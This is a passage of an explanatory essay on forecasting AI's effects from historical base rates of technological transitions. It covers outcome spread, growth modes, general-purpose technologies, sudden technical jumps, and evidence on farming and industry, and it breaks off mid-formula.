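# How often past technologies put the future at risk or in doubt, and what that means for AI forecasts

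## What it means for a technology to have a wide range of outcomes

Forecasts of the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) vary widely. Some economists expect a slight rise in output over a decade. Other forecasters expect growth fast enough to end material scarcity within a generation, and some expect AI to cause human extinction. People have made large claims for new technologies before, and some of those technologies did change the world. But did any of them make both great prosperity and ruin serious possibilities? If many did, a forecaster can learn from how those episodes turned out. If almost none did, the forecaster has to work out whether AI is a rare exception or some of the forecasts are exaggerated.

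*Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time* (Wynne and Derr, Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, 2025) shows a wide range of outcomes on a single chart. The chart starts with American output per person since 1870, which has grown by about 1.9% a year through two world wars, the Great Depression and the spread of electricity, the combustion engine and the computer. From 2024 the chart splits. One line continues the old trend to 2050, another shows a world in which machines can produce everything, and another shows human extinction. Wynne and Derr saw little empirical evidence for either extreme. They preferred a line on which AI adds 0.3 percentage points to yearly productivity growth for ten years, which would make Americans a few thousand dollars richer per person by 2050.

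More than a year later, economists still disagreed widely. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, write that published estimates of AI's effect on productivity "span orders of magnitude". In their own three scenarios, output in 2030 is 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% higher than it would be without AI. They attach no probabilities to these figures, and their model leaves out catastrophic risks. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) includes catastrophe among the three well-known forecasts it compares. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner suggests that growth could reach 30% a year by the end of the decade; ten years at that rate would multiply output almost fourteenfold. The economist Daron Acemoglu calculates a total gain of roughly 1% over ten years. The AI theorists Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent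 AI would probably kill everyone.

A forecaster who thinks AI has a wide range of outcomes has to give real probability to several of them at once. A list of rival forecasts does not by itself measure that uncertainty. Acemoglu's forecast is narrow, and so is Yudkowsky's main expectation, so the range appears only when the two are compared. Some forecasters do give real probability to several outcomes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is rapid, and 2% if it is slow.

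### Spread, magnitude and leverage

A technological transition is a period in which one or more new technologies lastingly change how societies produce, fight or govern. Transitions vary greatly in size. In *The impact of artificial intelligence*, Garfinkel (2023) distinguishes general-purpose technologies from revolutionary ones. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity or the digital computer, spreads through most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Its effects are broad but usually gradual. A revolutionary technology brings a period of unusually profound change. Garfinkel argues that AI would be revolutionary if it replaced human labor in most domains. Its closest precedents would then be the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming, and the Industrial Revolution.

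That distinction concerns magnitude, meaning how much a transition changed the world, for better or worse. Outcome spread, by contrast, is how widely the possible results of a transition differed, judged by the probabilities that were reasonable when it began.

Two technologies can have the same average outcome but different ranges of outcomes. In an imaginary example, technology A is certain to double world income, while technology B has an even chance of quadrupling it or reducing it to zero. A's gain is 100%. B's gain is either +300% or −100%, so its average is also (300 − 100) / 2 = 100%. The standard deviation, which measures how far results tend to lie from their average, is zero for A and 200 percentage points for B, because each of B's two results lies exactly 200 points from the average. Anyone who compared only the averages would rate the two technologies equal, but very few people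 would want to live through B.

The standard deviation also has a weakness. For example, a technology C might have a 99% chance of raising world income by 102% and a 1% chance of reducing it to zero.

| Technology | Possible results | Average gain | Standard deviation | Chance of ruin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +100% for certain | 100% | 0 points | 0% |
| B | +300% or −100%, even odds | 100% | 200 points | 50% |
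| C | +102% (99%) or −100% (1%) | 100% | about 20 points | 1% |

By standard deviation, C is much closer to A, a safe bet, than to B, even though C carries a one in a hundred chance of ending everything. When a transition might end in catastrophe, the forecaster should therefore state the chance of the worst result separately rather than rely on one summary number.

Technology A has great magnitude and no spread. A technology can also have a wide spread and turn out to have little magnitude. Suppose a weapon has an even chance of destroying civilization or never being used. If it is never used, daily life afterwards looks much as it did before, and a historian might record a minor episode, even though the spread was enormous.

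Arguments about AI often conflate the size of its effect with the spread of possible outcomes. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) examines whether AI will transform society and sets aside whether the change would be good or bad. Its "transformationalists" therefore include both optimists and pessimists, who agree that the effect will be large and may each be quite certain of the result. A forecaster assigns a large outcome spread when they expect AI to transform society but are unsure whether the change will be good or bad.

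Leverage is how far deliberate action at the time could have changed the lasting outcome. If B's result depends on a physical fact that nobody can alter, the spread is wide but there is no leverage. Now suppose the result depends partly on whether governments adopt a safety rule that would raise the chance of the good result from 50% to 60%. The average gain would rise from 100% to 140%, so the rule is worth 40% of present world income. Leverage can also exist without spread. If everyone is sure to adopt technology A, its result is certain, yet a coalition strong enough to ban it could have produced a different world if it had wanted to. Because the definition counts only lasting outcomes, people who delay a technology by ten years and end up in the same place have exercised very little leverage.

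Industry clearly changed the world, but whether it could easily have changed it in some other way is a separate question that is much harder to answer.

### Recovering the odds from a single result

Each transition happened only once for the world as a whole, so its outcome can't show whether it could have gone differently. If B turned out well, the survivors would look back on a quadrupling of income, just as they would after a technology that was certain to quadruple it, and if it turned out badly, nobody would be left to look back. Similarly, the smooth growth of the American economy since 1870 is consistent with every major technology having been safe, but also with some having been dangerous and people having been lucky.

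A forecaster needs the probabilities that a careful person could have defended on the evidence available at the time. What people actually believed is an unreliable guide, because they may have been badly informed or carried away. An observer with complete knowledge might have seen only one possible result, so using that observer's probabilities could shrink every spread of outcomes in history towards zero.

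One way to estimate what other outcomes a technology could have had is to compare places that adopted it independently. If ten regions without contact took up the same technology and nine ended with similar institutions, chance probably played a small part. If the ten results differed widely, chance probably played a larger one. This method works best for changes that happened region by region, and badly for a disaster that would strike the whole world at once.

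Near misses also provide evidence of how else a technology could have turned out. Suppose that investigators find ten separate occasions on which a technology almost caused a catastrophe, and judge that each had a 2% chance of causing one. The chance of at least one catastrophe would then be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. This result depends on the 2% estimate, which the investigators judged rather than observed.

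Predictions that informed people made at the time are another kind of evidence. Fisher and Severini describe how the American historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904 from the rate at which coal extraction was doubling. Adams later predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. An educated observer of the coal age could therefore take seriously the idea of limitless progress by a specific date. A single prediction like this is weak evidence of how likely the outcome was, because it gives no probability and because people remember striking predictions better than dull ones. A forecaster would want to know what Adams's better-informed contemporaries expected and what odds they would have accepted in a bet.

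### Why forecasts start from base rates

A forecaster can treat several past cases as a reference class, a set of cases similar enough to the new one to forecast from. The base rate of an outcome is the share of those cases in which it occurred. If two of forty comparable transitions ended in disaster, the base rate of disaster is 5%.

The argument for starting a forecast from the record of similar cases comes largely from psychology, and its best-known illustration is a textbook project. In *Daniel Kahneman: Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman recalls leading a team in Israel in the 1970s that was designing a high-school course on judgment and decision making. After about a year, he asked each member to write down how long a finished draft of the textbook would take. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how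 similar teams had fared from the same point. Fox replied that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He rated the present team slightly below average. Fox had known all this when he gave his own estimate, which was close to everyone else's, but he had not thought to apply it. The team carried on and finished eight years later.

Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky named the two ways of thinking. The inside view is based on the details of the case at hand, and the outside view on the record of similar cases. Kahneman calls the accuracy of the outside view in this instance "surely a fluke." His more general argument is that a planner can picture the main steps of a project, but not the many separate and unlikely things that might disrupt it. If a project faces fifty independent obstacles, each with a 3% chance of occurring, the chance of avoiding them all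 is only about 22%. The record of past projects already includes the illnesses, divorces and bureaucratic crises that nobody planned for.

*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) extended the point to decision makers in general, who tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect "the statistics of the past". According to *From Nobel Prize to project management*, the American Planning Association encouraged planners in 2005 to use the idea alongside traditional methods, especially for non-routine projects.

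Evidence from actual forecasting comes from the Good Judgment Project, whose volunteers predicted political and economic events in tournaments run by a US intelligence research agency between 2011 and 2015. The project randomly assigned some volunteers to a training course of an hour at most, and they scored between 6% and 12% better than the untrained, depending on the year. The course covered several techniques, and forecasters recorded which ones they used. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that the use of comparison classes was correlated with greater accuracy. This is only a correlation, and questions with good precedents may be easier. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, one of the project's leaders, taught forecasters to balance the two views. In *How much better can we get*, he also passes on Kahneman's warning that people under-use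 base rates more often than they over-use them.

All of this evidence concerns textbooks, construction and next year's politics. The LessWrong Wiki's *Outside view* records Yudkowsky's objection that such cases resemble one another far more than the internet resembles agriculture. This is a reason to give a base rate less weight, but a weaker reason to ignore it altogether, because a forecaster needs a starting point and the alternative is usually an unaided guess.

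The starting point is the prior, the probability given to a claim before the evidence at hand is counted. The posterior is the probability afterwards. Asked to guess the height of a woman in New York, in Kahneman's example, one should begin with the average for women in the city, and go higher on learning that her son is the starting center of his school basketball team. Bayes' rule gives the size of the adjustment:

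posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. The 5% base rate of disaster is equivalent to odds of 1 to 19. If the forecaster then learns something about the new technology that has a likelihood ratio of four, the odds become 4 to 19, and the posterior probability of disaster is about 17%. With a prior of one in a thousand, the same evidence would give a posterior of about 0.4%. Two people who agree on every fact about AI can therefore give probabilities of disaster that differ more than fortyfold, because they started from different sets of past cases.

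Differences of that size occur in practice. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff collected reference classes for the danger from artificial general intelligence (AGI) that surpasses humans, including earlier inventions, defective products and the arrival of newly capable species. These gave priors for human extinction by 2070 ranging from one in 10,000 to one in six. Freitas-Groff still finds the exercise useful because it shows which comparison a high or low estimate depends on. AI looks more worrying the more a forecaster relies on what humans did to other animals.

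The best comparison may also depend on what is being forecast. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, compares AI to nuclear technology for its risks, to the Industrial Revolution for its power to transform economies, and to personal computing and the internet for its continuity with what came before. A forecaster could reasonably use the Industrial Revolution to estimate how large AI's effects will be and nuclear weapons to estimate how widely its outcomes could vary, without claiming that AI is much like either.

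To use the past in a forecast of AI, a forecaster first has to decide which transitions to count and how often they occurred, then estimate how differently each could have gone. Those estimates may make disaster look too rare, because people can look back only from a world that survived, and the forecaster has to allow for that. The forecaster also has to consider whether this century is unusually early or unusually decisive, since a base rate drawn from ordinary centuries may then fit poorly. Finally, the forecaster must judge how closely AI resembles the earlier technologies, which determines how much the base rate should count, and combine the base rate with the evidence about AI itself.

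## Choosing which past transitions to count, and how often they occurred

Historians have no agreed list of technological transitions, so a forecaster who wants a base rate must first decide what an event must have done to count. The rate depends heavily on that decision. Four lists that a reasonable person might use contain between one and 24 transitions, over periods of 12,000 years or less, and give rates from under 1% to about 22% per century. For the years since 1750 alone, two of the lists give more than three transitions per century.

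A rate here is the number of entries divided by the number of centuries. A small rate is almost the same as the chance of at least one event in a given century, but a large rate is well above it. If events arrive at random at a steady rate r, that chance is 1 − e⁻ʳ, which is 1.7% for r = 0.017, 20% for r = 0.22, and 96% for r = 3.3.

### Changes in the speed of world growth

The strictest rule counts only events that changed how fast the whole world economy grows. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, by the economist Robin Hanson (1998, revised 2000), applied this rule to two million years of estimated world output. Nobody measured output for most of that time, so it was inferred from population, largely by the economic historian Brad De Long, on the grounds that consumption per person barely changed for most of history.

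Hanson found that three growth modes, meaning periods in which output doubles at a steady pace, fit the data. Output doubled about every 224,000 years under foraging and about every 909 years under farming, and Hanson estimated a doubling time of 6.3 years for industry. The actual economy of 2000 was doubling only about every 15 years because, in this model, the change from farming to industry was still under way.

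To join an old mode to a new one, Hanson used the formula

output = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

where x is what the old mode would produce alone, y is what the new mode would produce alone, and a sets how abrupt the change is. At a = 1 the two outputs simply add up, and a higher value gives a sharper switch. The best fit for the arrival of farming was 2.4, which makes sense if farmers and foragers competed for the same land and labor. For industry it was 0.094, a very gradual change. Better farming freed workers for industry, and industry supplied farmers with better tools.

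This gives two changes of mode, the same two episodes that Garfinkel picks as the closest precedents for far-reaching AI. If the count starts about 12,000 years ago, shortly before farming, the rate is

2 changes / 120 centuries = 0.017 per century, or 1.7%

The figure depends on where the period starts. Over Hanson's full two million years, the same two changes come to 0.01% per century. A forecaster who starts the period at farming because the interesting history begins there shouldn't count farming itself, which leaves one change in 120 centuries, or 0.8% per century. Two events are also very few for estimating a rate. If changes arrive at random, seeing two in 120 centuries is compatible, by the usual 95% standard, with any true rate between about 0.2% and 6% per century.

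Even the count of two is uncertain. Hanson also fitted a simpler model that just adds the modes together, but it required an extra mode with a 58-year doubling time, which took over around 1730 and was replaced by a 15-year mode around 1903. The two models fit the data about equally well, with average errors of 1.8% and 1.7%. Taken literally, the simpler one has three changes since foraging, which would raise the rate to 2.5% per century. Hanson thought the extra mode was probably only an approximation of a slow transition.

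Growth may have accelerated continuously, in which case there are no changes of mode to count. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* treats it as undisputed that growth has been far faster since the Industrial Revolution, but leaves open whether a new mode appeared or growth had been accelerating all along. Hanson tried one continuously accelerating curve, which reaches infinity in 2004. It fitted much worse than separate modes, with an average error of 10%, though it was at a slight disadvantage because it had fewer adjustable parameters.

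### General-purpose technologies

A looser rule counts every general-purpose technology. In *Economic Transformations* (2005), Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar credited such technologies with driving the West's growth over the last 10,000 years. *Position* (2023) reports that they counted 24 and summarizes their four conditions: the technology must be a single recognizable thing, come into wide use across the economy, have many uses, and create many spillovers. The list starts with the domestication of plants, some time after 9000 BC, and includes writing, bronze, iron, printing, the steam engine, electricity and the computer. It ends with nanotechnology, which was still largely a prospect in 2005.

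There are 24 entries in the 110 centuries from 9000 BC to 2005, or 0.22 per century, which is thirteen times the rate for growth modes. Ten of the entries come before 1750 and fourteen after it.

Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey later tightened the rule in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, which requires six traits. The most useful trait for excluding technologies is having no close substitutes. The historian Alexander Field had objected that a felt-tipped pen has many purposes but hardly matters. It fails this test because a person without one can use another pen. Hydrogen fuel cells do not qualify either, because engineers have not made them efficient enough for wide use. Lasers do qualify. They are used everywhere from hospitals to shop counters, although they never disrupted the economy the way most of the other entries did.

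In a review of *Economic Transformations*, the economic historian Joel Mokyr (2006) was not convinced by the book's choice of which technologies to include. He asked why ships qualify when screws, ball bearings and pulleys do not, and whether "factory production" is a technique at all. Bekar and colleagues accept that some cases will always be borderline, as they are when economists sort industries into monopolies and oligopolies.

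Some scholars recognize only steam, electricity and information technology since the Industrial Revolution, which would be about one per century, compared with 5.5 per century on the long list. Bekar and colleagues prefer the long list because they want to study how several such technologies interact, and a very short list leaves them little to study. That is a good reason for a theorist of growth but a weaker one for a forecaster, who needs the entries to be separate events. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes a compromise by the physicist and economist Robert Ayres, who grouped inventions into clusters and found five technological transformations since 1770, or about two per century.

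### Sudden jumps in technical performance

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) selected cases by the speed of progress, regardless of how important the result was. It took measurable trends, such as the height of the tallest structure or the time a message needs to cross the Atlantic, and used each trend's past rate of progress to calculate how many years early each new record came. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and a new machine takes it to 800. That is a hundred years of progress in five years, so the jump is 95 years.

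AI Impacts called a jump large if it was worth at least 100 years of earlier progress, and robust if it clearly broke with a well-established trend. By its 2020 update, the group had examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps worth at least ten years of progress. Only 14 were both large and robust, and these came from ten events.

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, goes through the ten. The earliest is the Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt, from about 2650 BC. The others all fall between the 1850s and 1987:

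- the steamship Great Eastern
- the first two working telegraph cables across the Atlantic
- the Paris Gun, a German artillery piece of the First World War
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight
- the George Washington Bridge
- nuclear weapons
- the intercontinental ballistic missile
- a ceramic that conducts electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures

Ten events in the 47 centuries since Djoser is 0.21 per century, nearly the same rate as for general-purpose technologies. The match is a coincidence, since the two lists describe very different things. One of the ten events is the Great Eastern, a ship that weighed about five times as much as any earlier one, but its owners apparently never filled its holds, and it lost money for years. The steam engine, electricity and the computer are not among the ten. Neither is the printing press. Book production leapt after its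 invention, but the earlier trend was too unclear for the researchers to call the jump robust.

The worldwide rate also depends on how many trends were studied. If AI Impacts had studied 76 equally promising trends, it would probably have found about twenty such events, which would have doubled the rate for the same history. The rate per trend avoids this problem, and AI Impacts puts it at 0.001 large, robust jumps per year, or about 10% per century. The group calls its frequencies a loose upper bound because it chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps.

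*A prior for technological discontinuities* examines 50 technologies from Wikipedia's history of technology, a list that nobody compiled with jumps in mind. It classes 12 of them, or 24%, as having had a big jump. If a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter tests, which is a guess, the share falls to 8%, compared with 32% of the trends that AI Impacts examined. The paper's classifications were quick personal judgments, so the 24% and the 8% are both uncertain. Still, a fourfold gap is about what one would expect, given that AI Impacts was looking for jumps.

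### Means of destroying civilization

Danger is not a criterion in any of these rules. For a forecast of catastrophe, the most relevant list would contain technologies that gave people a plausible means of destroying civilization. A workable rule is to include a technology if, once it was in use, informed people could describe how it might end civilization worldwide without further invention.

Nuclear weapons clearly meet this rule. Makrehchi lists seven great historical shifts, from writing to the internet, and attaches a civilization-scale risk only to nuclear weapons. Their arrival was also unusually abrupt. By Grace's figures, chemists took a thousand years to make explosives about four times as powerful for their weight, and then the first atomic bombs were more than two thousand times as powerful as the best of those. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological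 advancements*, finds that the first version of a new technology is almost always of very little practical use, which gives people time to get used to it. For example, the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic took 16 hours to send 98 words and failed within weeks. Korzekwa's clearest exception is the atomic bomb, because the Manhattan Project had to produce a usable weapon quickly, in secret and from scarce materials.

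One entry in 120 centuries is a rate of 0.8% per century. A looser rule could add engineered pathogens, and perhaps fossil fuels if technologies that cause ruin slowly also count. Adding both would triple the rate. AI has to stay off the list because the forecaster is trying to find out whether it belongs there.

The rule also requires that the destruction be worldwide, which excludes the three-masted sailing ship. That ship brought Europeans, and with them smallpox, to the Americas, where whole societies collapsed. It would have a strong case for inclusion if the rule covered the destruction of a single civilization, though nobody building one in Lisbon in 1480 could have foreseen the result. The list counts technologies that provide the means of worldwide destruction, even though that destruction has never happened. Estimating the chance that it will happen is a separate problem.

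### Years, doublings or births

Across the four lists, 25 of the 37 entries fall after 1750, although that period makes up only about 2% of the last 12,000 years. For general-purpose technologies, the rate rises about sixtyfold, from 0.09 per century before 1750 to 5.5 after, so a single average over the whole period doesn't describe the Bronze Age or the present well.

One response is to use only recent centuries. *A prior for technological discontinuities* shows that the choice of starting point then has a large effect. On average, 1,055 years passed between the first mention of a technology and its first big jump, a rate of about 0.1% per year. If we leave out printing and count from 1750 or from when work on the technology began, whichever was later, the average falls to 88 years, or about 1% per year.

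Another response is to measure time in doublings of world output instead of years. In Hanson's preferred model, output doubled about 8.9 times under foraging, 7.6 times under farming and at least 9.2 times under industry. Two changes of mode in roughly 26 doublings is a rate of 0.078 per doubling. At Hanson's doubling time of 15 years, a century contains 6.7 doublings, so we should expect 0.52 changes. If world output grows by 3% a year instead, it doubles about every 23 years and the figure is 0.33. These rates are roughly 20 to 30 times the 1.7% that comes from counting years.

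Another advantage of counting by doublings is that the rate depends less on when the period starts. Extending the period from 12,000 years to two million cuts the rate per century to less than a hundredth, but it cuts the rate per doubling by only about a third, because so little growth happened before farming. General-purpose technologies also look much more regular when counted this way. If the farming mode roughly covers the ten entries before 1750 and the industrial mode the fourteen after, there were 1.3 technologies per doubling in the earlier period and 1.5 in the later one, so the sixtyfold acceleration nearly vanishes. Some of this regularity may be accidental, since people remember recent inventions better than ancient ones. It would also appear if new technologies caused the doublings, rather than the other way round.

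Counting by births gives a figure in between. Demographers roughly estimate that over 100 billion people have been born since farming began. About 130 million are now born each year, or 13 billion per century, so two changes per 100 billion births would mean about 0.26 changes per century at today's birth rate.

The right measure depends on what causes a transition. Calendar time suits a hazard that doesn't depend on human activity, such as an asteroid strike. Births make sense if each person has some small chance of making the crucial discovery. Hanson suggests that a faster growth mode may only be possible once the economy reaches a certain size, or that people in a larger economy make more attempts to find one. Both ideas favor economic doublings. None of the three measures fits nuclear weapons well, because physicists discovered fission shortly before a world war and a government then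 chose to pay for a bomb.

Hanson used the doublings to forecast when the next growth mode would arrive. If industry had lasted for as many doublings as foraging or farming, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996, both before the 2000 revision. Assuming 16 doublings, as in the earlier growth of animal brains, gave 2072. Other ways of counting gave dates from 2067 to 2120. Hanson concluded that a much faster mode was very likely within a century, with output perhaps doubling every two weeks.

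Hanson also tested the models by using only data up to 1900 to predict how much output would grow by 2000. The simple model predicted 35-fold growth, close to the actual 37-fold. The preferred model predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the arrival of industry about forty years too late. This is a reason to trust the forecast dates less than the growth rates, though there have been too few past changes to trust either very much.

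### Electricity as a large change with a small spread

Of the four lists, electricity appears only on the one for general-purpose technologies. Its magnitude was very large because it changed nearly everything people do, but its outcome spread was small, which shows that a big technology need not be dangerous.

Electricity took decades to adopt. Researchers had studied electricity and magnetism for some 200 years before the telegraph put them to practical use early in the nineteenth century. A practical dynamo, which turns motion into electric current, followed in 1867. Two economists who compared electricity with information technology dated the electrical era from 1894 to 1930, or 27 to 63 years after the dynamo. Bekar and colleagues regard any such dates as somewhat arbitrary, because inventors are still building on electricity.

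The productivity gains from electric motors came late because factories had to change their layout. A steam engine drove all the machines in a building from one central shaft, and the machines that needed the most power had to stand nearest to it. Once each machine had its own motor, owners could arrange the machines in the order of the work. This helped make Ford's assembly line possible, and its methods took decades more to spread through American industry.

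Steam had followed a similar course. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) cites economic historian Nicholas Crafts's finding that steam raised productivity noticeably only after 1830, because steam-powered industries were at first a small part of the economy. *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology* (Crafts, 2021) found that both steam and electricity had big effects on productivity after a substantial lag.

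Electricity's effects also lasted. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) contrast general-purpose technologies with the light bulb, which raised productivity growth only until nearly everyone had one. But electrification left no obvious break in the long American growth trend that Wynne and Derr charted.

An engineer in 1890 knew that electric current could kill a worker or start a fire, and that a failed power station could leave a district in the dark. These harms were local. A town that regretted adopting electricity could return to gas and steam, which its neighbors were still using. Towns and factories adopted electricity one at a time, and *Engines of Power* (2021) points out that some countries find new uses for general-purpose technologies faster than others. People could therefore learn from early mistakes before most of the world could repeat them. Nothing known in 1890 gave an informed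 person reason to fear that generators would end civilization.

An example with invented numbers illustrates how narrow the range was. Suppose the engineer thought electricity might add between zero and one percentage point to yearly growth for fifty years. People would then be about 64% richer in the best case than in the worst. That is a large difference, but even in the worst case they would be as well off as they would have been without electricity.

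Outcome spread leaves out dangers that nobody could have foreseen at the beginning, and the engineer could not see very far. Electricity made the computer possible, and through it much that might yet prove dangerous. It has also become so hard to replace that a long blackout would do far more harm now than in 1890. A small spread in 1890 therefore means only that people had no good reason for alarm at the time, not that nothing terrible could ever have followed.

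### How a list goes wrong

The easiest mistake is to pick only dramatic cases. A list probably has this problem if nobody can name an entry that turned out to be dull or a candidate that failed. Korzekwa acknowledges that AI Impacts' sample leans this way, because many of the candidates came from people who suggested possible jumps, and the researchers favored those with clear measures of progress. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing the selection rule before looking at the outcomes and applying it to a source compiled for another purpose.

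Unsuitable data can also lead researchers to exclude a technology that belongs on the list. The economists Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas used patent citations to test whether electricity was a general-purpose technology. They concluded that it was not, because later patents cited electrical ones less often, and from a narrower range of fields, than the two economists expected. Bekar and colleagues replied that someone patenting a washing machine or a radio had no reason to mention that it ran on electricity. By 1976, when the citation data began, electricity was so common that inventors took it for granted.

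A transition that has been counted more than once usually appears as a cluster of entries with a common cause. The steam engine, the factory system, the railway and the iron steamship are four general-purpose technologies, but all belong to the industrialization that Hanson counts once. The domestication of plants and the domestication of animals are two entries for one Neolithic Revolution. AI Impacts lists two telegraph cables laid eight years apart, and also lists the Great Eastern, the ship that laid the second. Adding the hydrogen bomb to a list of means of destroying civilization would also be double counting. Using Ayres's five clusters instead of the fourteen separate technologies since 1750 cuts the rate from 5.5 per century to about two. However, Mokyr's review gives a reason not to merge entries too freely. According to the book he reviews, steam was a fairly minor factor in the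 Industrial Revolution between 1760 and 1830, so technologies from the same period don't necessarily have a common cause.

Treating magnitude as spread is a harder mistake to spot, because the arithmetic can be correct. People make it when they take the 0.22 per century for general-purpose technologies as the rate at which humanity has put its future at risk. They also make it when they argue that AI must be safe because electricity was, or dangerous because it will matter as much as electricity did. To check for this mistake, a forecaster can write down, for each entry, the worst result that an informed person at the time could have given, say, a 1% chance. For nuclear weapons that result is the end of civilization, and for electricity it is far less severe. Farming and industry are harder to judge, because the answer depends on how differently each could have gone.

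The table gives the rates per century before any merging of related entries. The counts end in 2005 for general-purpose technologies, 2020 for sudden jumps, and 2026 for the other two categories.

| List | Entry rule | Entries | Period | Rate per century | Entries since 1750 | Rate since 1750 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth modes (Hanson) | World output begins to double much faster | 2 | 12,000 years | 0.017 | 1 | 0.4 |
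| General-purpose technologies (Lipsey and colleagues) | Wide use, many purposes, many spillovers | 24 | 11,000 years | 0.22 | 14 | 5.5 |
| Sudden jumps (AI Impacts) | At least 100 years of progress at once, clearly off trend | 10 | 4,700 years | 0.21 | 9 | 3.3 |
| Means of destroying civilization | Informed people could describe how it might end civilization worldwide | 1 | 12,000 years | 0.008 | 1 | 0.4 |

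## Estimating how differently farming and industry could have gone

Farming and industry are the two largest technological transitions on record, but we have different kinds of evidence about how else each could have gone. People took up farming separately in many parts of the world, so archaeologists can compare what happened in each place. Industrialization began once, in Britain, and every country that industrialized later could copy Britain, so historians can only argue about how else it might have gone.

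### Farming began many times

People in at least eleven regions domesticated plants or animals independently, according to *Let's go fishing*, a study of how small-scale societies get their food. The earliest domesticated cereals date from about 12,000 to 11,000 years ago. *Unravelling domestication* points out that early farmers lived in settings as different as tropical forests, deserts and high mountains, and argues that no single cause can explain every case.

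The many separate starts suggest that farming was likely to appear somewhere. Suppose 22 regions had suitable plants and animals, and each had an even chance of developing farming. Eleven starts would then be typical. If the regions were independent, the chance that none developed farming would be 1 in 2²², or about one in four million.

The regions were not fully independent, because they shared a climate. Humans had lived for more than 200,000 years without farming, as far as anyone knows, and then people in several regions started farming within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age. Warmer and steadier weather probably helped them all. The eleven starts are therefore good evidence that farming was likely once the climate improved, but much weaker evidence about what would have happened if the cold had lasted.

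Farming also developed slowly. People in the Levant, at the eastern end of the Mediterranean, were gathering wild grain and starting to settle down about 20,000 years ago, long before anyone there depended on crops (Stock, Pomeroy and colleagues, 2023, *Long-term trends in human body size track regional variation in subsistence transitions*). Many later communities both grew crops and hunted for hundreds or thousands of years, so it is hard to find a moment when anyone could have decided against farming.

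### Health, height and the rise of states

Hunger and disease in childhood stunt growth, so adult height is a rough guide to the health of people who died 8,000 years ago. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a review that found falling height in 14 analyses of populations from Europe, Africa, Asia, the Middle East and the Americas. The fall seems to have been especially large in South Asia, where *Ancient origins of low lean mass among South Asians* estimates it at about 9 centimeters for men.

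Height also depends on genes, and farmers often moved into new land and displaced the foragers who lived there. Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022), in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, tried to separate the effect of genes from other causes. For 167 prehistoric Europeans, they estimated height from bones and compared it with a score for the height predicted by each person's DNA. Relative to their genetic scores, early farmers were 3.82 centimeters shorter than the foragers before them. Most of this loss was later reversed. By the same measure, Copper Age people were 1.95 centimeters taller than early farmers, and Iron Age people were 3.27 centimeters taller.

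This evidence is limited because the genetic scores explained only about 8% of the variation in height, and only 23 of the 167 people lived before farming. When Marciniak and colleagues also adjusted for ancestry, the gap between foragers and early farmers shrank to 2.82 centimeters. If there were no real difference, a gap that large would still turn up about 12% of the time.

Stock and colleagues studied far more skeletons, 3,507 from seven regions, but did not match them to DNA. They found no common pattern. In the Levant, men became shorter between about 20,000 and 9,000 years ago, so the decline began long before farming, and height then held steady for 6,000 years. Height was also fairly steady in China. People in South Asia became shorter, while people in central and northern Europe became taller, possibly because they evolved the ability to digest milk as adults. The results conflict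 even within Europe. In *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016) studied 407 skeletons from central and southeast Europe and found impaired growth followed by 6,000 years of gradual recovery.

The seven regions amount to fewer than seven independent trials, because the first farmers in Europe and the Nile Valley used crops from the Levant. The Levant and China are the closest to independent, since people there domesticated their own plants over thousands of years. Height changed little in both places once farming was established, but varied more where people adopted crops from elsewhere. Someone who knew only that farming was about to reach a region could not have predicted whether its people would become taller or shorter.

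Farming's political effects were more alike. States arose with little or no outside model in about half a dozen places, including Mesopotamia, Egypt, northern China, Mesoamerica and the Andes, and all of them already had farming. But thousands of years passed between the first crops and the first states. Highlanders in New Guinea farmed for some 7,000 years without forming a state, and archaeologists have found no clear sign of kings or palaces in the large, planned cities of the Indus Valley. Farming made rulers, taxes and armies possible, and over thousands of years it made them likely in many regions, but their timing and power varied a good deal.

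### What one early start can prove

No such comparison is possible for industry, but Nicholas Crafts argued that scholars had still drawn large conclusions from Britain's lead. He made this argument in a well-known 1977 article, which grew out of a working paper, Crafts (1975), *Industrial Revolution in England and France*. He treated two English cotton-spinning machines, the spinning jenny and the water frame, as the decisive inventions. Historians had offered many reasons why the English made them before the French, from the structure of farming to national character. Crafts objected that these historians were reasoning backwards. They knew that England had come first, so they assumed that its economy must have been better suited to doing so.

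A statistician might try to settle the matter by writing the date of the decisive inventions in each country as

date = a + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + … + e

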